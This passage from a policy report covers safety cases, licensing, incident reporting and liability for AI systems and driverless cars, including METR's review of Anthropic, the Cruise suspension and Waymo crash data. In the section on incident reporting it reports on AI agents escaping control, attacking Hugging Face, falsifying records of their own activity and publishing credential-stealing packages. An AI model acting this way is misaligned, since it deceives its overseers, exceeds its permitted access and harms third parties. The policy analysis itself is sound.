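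METR examined this argument with access to some unpublished material. Its main objections, set out in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concern the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who saw a 40 per cent chance would have had to choose that answer, though 40 per cent is not "very low". Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them, but noted that employees may feel less free to report a high risk in a conversation than in a survey.

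One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The conclusion about risk also did not follow from the claim about full automation. Even if every employee was right, models might speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This differs from the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because thousands of researchers would probably have noticed if a model could do their jobs, whereas the risk of a rare fire can go unnoticed for 30 years.

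An earlier outside review of another part of Anthropic's work was more favorable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. The two results suggest that an outside reviewer can distinguish a good argument from a poor one by the same company.

METR began reviewing the research section on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the report did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

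Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, it was holding back a more powerful internal model but not slowing development broadly. A safety case would need a limit fixed in advance, like the building company's $50,000, so that everyone knew how high a rating would require the company to stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not, and thought it should next time.

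### The European model report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the nearest thing to a required safety case for frontier models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A developer that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, this report explains how the developer identified and analysed the model's systemic risks (those serious enough to affect society widely) and what it did to reduce them. The developer must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A developer that explains both properly has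 written much of a safety case, including its main defeaters.

Unlike under the offshore rules, nobody has to accept the report before the model goes on sale. The AI Office can now restrict a model, demand documents and obtain access to test the model, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Officials can use these powers to test an argument they doubt, but only after the launch, when customers may already depend on the model, and the burden has partly moved back to the regulator.

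### Who judges the argument

The usefulness of a safety case depends on how well its reader understands it. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now produce a well-written case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. At the building company, an inspector could ask the finance director what would happen if a supplier changed its bank. A director who had only signed the document would struggle to answer. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone.

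Whoever reviews a safety case also needs the power to reject it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had no such power, and METR could only publish its disagreement. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed its own framework, which could leave a bad argument unchallenged. A licensing authority could withhold permission until the case is good enough, as the offshore regulator does. If only one claim is weak, it could approve the system with tighter limits. For example, if it doubted the building company's error rate, it could approve payments of up to $500 instead of $5,000, which would cut the largest possible loss from each mistake by 90% while the company collected better evidence.

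Expert readers are scarce, but the number needed is not enormous. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. If 20 frontier models were released a year, one review of that size for each would take 80 person-months, or about seven people working full time. A separate review for each of four kinds of risk would take about 27 people. These figures allow for only one round of questions, and a developer under commercial pressure would want answers in less than three months.

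The AI Office would need many more people than that for all its duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Until the Office has that many, developers may reasonably expect officials to file many model reports without testing the arguments in them.

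## Self-driving vehicles: permits, safety cases and liability together

In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. The officer could not write a ticket because state traffic law applied only to human drivers. According to AutoSpies, police could cite driverless cars only for parking violations until July 2026.

Since 1 July 2026, officers in California who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", as there is no driver to ticket. The notice, introduced by a 2024 law, AB 1777, records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. Section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code gives the manufacturer 72 hours to pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

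The notice carries no fine. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers answer for violations in traffic court, but the Judicial Council of California (2024), which sets policy for the state's courts, opposed that as unworkable. Under the final law, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute the notice. The office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, expected the DMV to use the notices to track safety and adjust companies' permits.

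Reporting violations to the DMV makes sense for a fleet because its cars share software. If a driverless taxi makes an illegal U-turn because it misreads a type of road sign, every car with the same software may do the same wherever that sign appears, whereas a person's illegal U-turn reveals something about only one driver. A $200 fine would have little effect on the company, but twenty notices from similar junctions could help the DMV find the fault. However, the DMV depends on the company to forward the notices.

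### Permits in California

A company needs a series of permits to run driverless vehicles in California. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the current rules, which the state adopted in April 2026. The company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

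The test miles are weak evidence by themselves. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about an 82 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive roughly 740,000 miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes no more often than human drivers.

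The California DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case, but it does not see all of it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies submit a description of the case and of how their evidence supports it, because the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also decided not to require any particular technical standard, since the industry has several and none covers everything. An official who reads the description can spot a gap in the argument more easily than a badly designed test.

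Companies must keep reporting to the DMV after they get a permit. They used to report each "disengagement", meaning each time a car left autonomous mode during testing. The DMV dropped this requirement because the counts included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Reporting disengagements also gave companies that wanted a low count a reason to tell their test drivers to intervene less. Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled.

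If the reports concern the DMV, it can limit the size of a company's fleet, where and how fast the cars drive, or the weather they drive in. It can also suspend the permit. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

### What Cruise left out

The DMV used its strongest power against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. According to Cruise, the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her and seriously injuring her.

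Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension*, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it was suspending Cruise's driverless permits immediately and indefinitely.

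The DMV acted mainly because it thought the cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The misrepresentation would have justified action even if engineers had fixed the software immediately. An authority learns about most crashes from the company's own cameras and logs, so it cannot supervise a company that decides how much of the footage to show.

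Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that Cruise officials had not intentionally deceived anyone (Fortune, 2024). Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion looked weaker after Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

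Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $500,000 to settle that criminal case, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also regulates taxi services. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never restarted its driverless taxi service, and GM, which had spent over $10 billion on the company, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

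Prosecutors could not have charged anyone with driving the Cruise car dangerously. They had no human act to assess under criminal law until employees began describing the crash to regulators. A duty to report accurately can therefore make mens rea, or a guilty mind, relevant again in a case where the machine's conduct involves none.

### The company in place of the driver in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California by changing the law on who is legally responsible for the driving. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three steps of control under the Act. Regulators first check that the vehicle meets technical standards (type approval), then decide whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver (authorisation), and continue to supervise it on the road.

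The transport secretary has to apply a statement of safety principles when deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. The Act requires these principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* explains that ministers will also use the principles to assess self-driving vehicles' performance every year.

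Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle runs red lights, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation.

The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. If it speeds while the person reads a newspaper, the person commits no offence. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. They remain responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts. When a vehicle has no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

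The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold what they should disclose. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. An edited account of a crash, like the one Cruise gave, would be an obvious case for prosecution.

A separate 2018 law covers compensation. The insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The injured dialysis patient in the purchasing example would be much better off under a rule like this, because the insurer would pay first and could afford to argue with the developer afterwards about training data and stock records.

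Nobody has yet tested this system. The government has never listed a vehicle under the 2018 law (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. The government published its draft safety principles in June and took comments until September. CMS expects the full system, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

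### The United Nations rules

Carmakers sell the same models in many countries, so a UN forum in Geneva writes common vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. There are two closely related texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and Canada.

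Older vehicle rules mostly set pass-or-fail tests, such as a maximum stopping distance. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting of the new rules told the forum that they depend more on three other controls.

The first is a safety management system, which is the company's set of procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and learning from incidents. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the driving system's whole life and that manufacturers must have it audited. An auditor might follow one software update through the company to see who checked it and whether they had the authority to stop it.

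The manufacturer must also submit a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulations, track tests and driving on real roads as the evidence. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, since a simulated pedestrian may behave more predictably than a real one. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that it cannot rely on learning that modifies it in real time. Such learning could gradually make the system different from the one described in the safety case.

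After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report specified kinds of incident to the authorities. This is a useful check on the other two controls. Auditors of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case looked mainly at how engineers had produced it, and an audit of management procedures could have the same flaw. A run of crashes would contradict a carmaker's safety case, however well organised the paperwork was.

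Adoption in Geneva does not by itself allow self-driving cars on the road. Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of notification, so it cannot take effect before late December 2026. The other text needs national legislation or rulemaking. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the United States would have to implement it through its own regulatory process.

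### What the crash figures show

The best independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It leaves out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

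Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, even a scratched bumper, whereas people often do not report minor crashes to the police, so the two kinds of record are not directly comparable. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They concluded that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of the crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars.

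| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
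| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous for them than human drivers are.

The researchers had to judge which incidents were too minor to report, and their choices could have favoured Waymo. Police were involved in 16 per cent of the incidents they excluded on these grounds. If that share also applies to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 49 of the cars' 308 excluded incidents. Adding all 49 back would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate. This adjustment is probably too harsh on Waymo, because people may call the police about a robot taxi when they wouldn't about an ordinary car.

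Waymo's own newer figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The rounded counts imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 Waymo expected from human drivers, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58. If the human rates are treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for these reductions are roughly 79 to 85 per cent and 85 to 99 per cent.

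Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, is about two and a half times the one IIHS used. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. But it also counts more injury crashes for its own cars, because it includes minor injuries that IIHS left out. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars is about 0.18 times the human rate by Waymo's method and 0.19 times by IIHS's. Two different methods give nearly the same ratio, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers.

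Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from how they drive. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers crashes from every company that reports to the federal regulator, and estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the seat, and that its crashes with airbag deployments have also fallen by 82 per cent.

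Most companies do not publish mileage, so Jang compared the kinds of crash their cars have. In severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 23). Human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they are hit from behind. The result covers companies other than Waymo, but it does not show whether any of them has cars that crash more or less often than human drivers do.

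Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the human safety standard Waymo surpasses is far too low. Waymo accepts that a sober, attentive driver would be a useful comparison, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. This is a problem for Britain, whose legal standard is the careful and competent driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the nearest available figures, which come from insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries.

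The main gap is still evidence on deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, which is consistent with the RAND mileage calculation.

### A jury divides the blame

Even when crash rates are low, the people a car does hit still have to go to court. The largest recent award came from a case about driver assistance, where a person is supposed to stay in charge. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

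McGee was plainly careless and could be held liable as the driver under the older law, but in August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* also found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The victims had argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let people use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million, to which the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

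Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. A tug owner made much the same argument about radios in *The T.J. Hooper* and lost. Florida's attorney general wants the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

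The jury's division of blame would suit many accidents involving AI agents. The employee who told the purchasing agent to cut costs resembles McGee, because both relied on a system they had stopped watching. The developer resembles Tesla if it let customers use the agent for work it could not do safely. When a car has no driver, blame can no longer be divided between driver and company, and the claim against the company depends on how well the car should have driven.

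People harmed by driverless cars can usually collect compensation. California requires companies that test these cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. That would cover most crashes, though apparently not the settlement Cruise reached. A similar sum would not cover a gas leak from a chemical plant controlled by AI agents.

### What general-purpose agents lack

A self-driving car has a defined operating area, called its operational design domain. Waymo's permit might cover certain streets, speeds and weather, and Waymo can focus its tests on those. Even then, results vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. A general-purpose agent has no such limits, and a good record at one kind of work is weak evidence of how well it will do another.

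Deployers can limit what their agents do. The purchasing company could restrict its agent to five hospitals, a list of approved products and orders below $5,000. The developer of the underlying model cannot set such limits, because its customers will use the model for purposes it has not thought of.

Cars also have a human benchmark, thanks to a century of police reports and traffic surveys. Some office work could have one too. If the company's records showed that its human buyers wrongly cancelled 1 order in 2,000, the agent would need about 6,000 test orders without a wrongful cancellation to show that it was no worse. Few companies keep such records, and the people who did the work may leave before anyone measures their error rate. Human performance is also a poor guide to what is safe for an agent that finds software flaws faster than any person.

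The mile is the hardest part of self-driving oversight to reproduce for AI agents. Miles are easy to count, and one mile of city driving is roughly as risky as another. An agent's tasks are not comparable in this way, since an order for pens and an order for dialysis tubing would each count as one task. A hospital could get a usable error rate for critical supplies by requiring those orders to be counted separately. Comparing developers would require an agreed definition of a task and a duty to publish the numbers. Among self-driving companies, only Waymo published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a rate, and Teoh and colleagues want the government to make such reporting compulsory.

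The rules on disclosure and responsibility are easier to apply to AI agents because they do not depend on miles driven. A legislature could name one company that must answer for each agent, make it a crime to hide safety information from the regulator, and have an insurer compensate victims before anyone argues about fault. It could also adopt California's notices, so that a supplier that received a false email from an agent could report it to the authority as well as to the company.

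Those reports depend on someone noticing the harm. A car crash leaves wreckage immediately, and someone usually sees it happen. The hospital did not discover its missing tubing for nine days, and an agent that copies a database may leave no visible sign.

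## How controls before release are used after something goes wrong

If an agent does harm that nobody sees, its developer may be the only one able to discover what happened. Laws that require developers to report incidents then largely determine whether anyone else finds out. Authorities need these reports to decide whether to order changes, and victims may need them to know whom to sue.

### Which incidents a developer must report

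California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident". All three laws use the same definition, which covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if this causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
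- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law could have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

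That attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so deception is the only remaining criterion it could meet. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception is now stronger, because some agents are known to have falsified records of their own activity. The attack also probably happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into practice targets, not whether they would deceive it.

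The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think the attack was too far removed from mass deaths or a billion-dollar loss. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents escaping together shows how a much worse attack might begin. But OpenAI could argue that the attack only revealed an existing risk and didn't increase it. The definition doesn't settle which is right, and a developer has a strong incentive to choose the reading that lets it stay silent.

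Legislators chose this narrow definition. An amendment to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original bill would have covered incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute preferred that version because a stolen model is dangerous before anyone uses it to hurt people, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

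Even a legally required report may contain little information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains that a Californian developer need only state when the incident happened and why it was reportable, describe it briefly, and indicate whether the model was being used internally. The state's emergency services office can't use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation. It can share reports with other parts of government, but not with other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

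### The European reporting duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

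The legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, before they added rules for general-purpose models. As a result, it might cover the injured dialysis patient, because one person's serious injury is enough even if the model caused it only indirectly. But it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because a cyberattack would have to count as serious harm to property, and LawAI thinks "property" here probably means physical objects.

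The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that extend "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains a similar duty. Neither document binds the courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would take a risk by ignoring its interpretation.

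A second difficulty is that the Act generally covers models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

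OpenAI's prototype was never meant for release, but the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident under the Act, because a report that left out the prototype would omit the main attacker. If the prototype had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI may have believed that the law did not cover the RubyGems incident, and it could be right on a narrow reading.

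### Repairing the reporting laws

In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told officials to consider a wider definition that would include recent losses of control. The recommendations followed in November and included wider reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the legislature has not yet acted.

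LawAI's proposal for California would replace the deception test with events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report if a model got around its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, or if someone stole unreleased weights, even if no one was harmed. The duty would include near misses and cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

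This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without an argument about catastrophic risk. It might also produce more reports than anyone could read, because models get around controls so often. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a day and a model broke a restriction in 1 of every 1,000, the state would receive 100 reports a day. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and fast reports for the few that need an immediate response. Developers could list contained incidents in a quarterly table and immediately report any that reached an outside system.

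A wider definition helps only if the developer notices the incident. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years. It would also let the state compel records and testimony.

LawAI also suggests that the EU could reward incident reporting, as aviation authorities do. An American pilot who accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though not if the report concerns a crime or an accident. A similar rule could protect an AI developer from a fine for an incident it promptly reported, but it should not stop victims from claiming compensation.

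### Who can order a correction or a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can ultimately only impose fines. Article 93 seems to contradict him on the formal power, though he seems to be right that fines are what enforce it. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent of that (€600 million) for refusing a request.

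California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but he must persuade a judge to make a developer change its practices, as he is trying to do with OpenAI. The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers to have verified procedures for carrying it out. Congress is also considering emergency powers, but none of the proposals was law by late November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

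Some developers say they want the government to have stronger powers. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as aviation authorities can ground aircraft.

An emergency power would have to cover models in internal use too. A shutdown order should also require the developer to store a copy of the model securely. Otherwise the developer could comply by deleting the model, and a victim's expert could no longer rerun it.

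### When breaking a safety rule proves carelessness

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took too little care, which can be much easier if the defendant broke a safety rule. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that breaking the rule without an excuse was negligence in itself. Many American courts follow this approach, while others treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. Either way, the victim has to prove that the breach caused the harm.

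The rule must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored a requirement to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule existed to stop animals from spreading disease.

Suppose the purchasing company's licence required a human buyer to confirm every cancellation of medical supplies, and the company switched this check off to save time. The dialysis patient would have a strong claim, because the condition existed to protect patients from missing supplies. If the company had instead broken a rule about encrypting invoices, a claim based on that breach would fail, as the sheep owner's did, because the rule was not meant to prevent that kind of harm.

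The lack of a licence may do little to prove fault. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor treated a woman without a medical licence, and she became paralysed. New York's highest court held that she still had to prove that he had lacked the care and skill of a qualified practitioner. By the same reasoning, a court might refuse to infer that an AI agent was unsafe just because it was unlicensed. New York later changed this rule for unlicensed medical treatment, and a legislature that licenses agents could also specify the legal effect of operating one without a licence.

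*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that even voluntary frameworks, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry legal weight, because a court may consult them to decide what a reasonable developer would do. This is plausible, but guidance to "manage" a risk will be of little help to a claimant if it doesn't specify how.

### What following the rules proves

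Following every safety rule usually helps a defendant but doesn't fully protect it, because the rules often set only a minimum. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about plutonium contamination, the company argued that it had largely complied with federal nuclear safety rules. The US Supreme Court held that federal regulation did not bar a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages.

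Approval sometimes gives a company much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during an operation on a patient's heart. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's main claims under state law. He could have sued the manufacturer for violating the FDA's requirements, but not for failing to exceed them.

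In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), however, the same court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had gone through 510(k) clearance, the lighter process that most AI medical devices use. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a full review and only 20 on a clearance. More importantly, to clear a device, the FDA checked whether it resembled an older one, not whether it was safe.

This distinction makes sense for AI. If officials have examined and approved a particular design choice, there is a case for not letting a jury second-guess them. An annual audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework gives a court no comparable reason to protect the developer, and the auditor's approval is almost irrelevant if the framework never mentioned the danger that injured someone.

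### Audit reports and safety cases as evidence

Audit reports and safety cases can matter to a lawsuit even when the company broke no rule. If an auditor told the purchasing company in March that the agent could cancel orders without approval, and the patient was injured in June, the company could not claim ignorance. Its failure to act might even support a finding of recklessness. A report that found no problem would help the company only if the audit had covered cancellations.

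A safety case can provide the figures for Judge Hand's formula. The company's safety case might have listed the possibility that a ward kept its stock in a separate system, with an estimated 1 in 200 chance each year of this causing an injury costing $2 million. The expected loss would be $10,000 a year. If asking every ward about its records would have cost $1,500 and the company accepted the risk instead, the patient's lawyer could prove carelessness from the company's own figures. If asking would have cost $40,000, the same document would help the company show that its choice was reasonable.

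The context stated in a safety case also affects who is to blame. If the developer's case covered only office supplies and its salesperson sold the agent to a company that buys for hospitals, the case would show that the developer had no evidence the agent was safe for that use. If the salesperson had warned the buyer not to use the agent for medical orders, the purchasing company would bear most of the blame.

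### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) connects safety rules to compensation more directly. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

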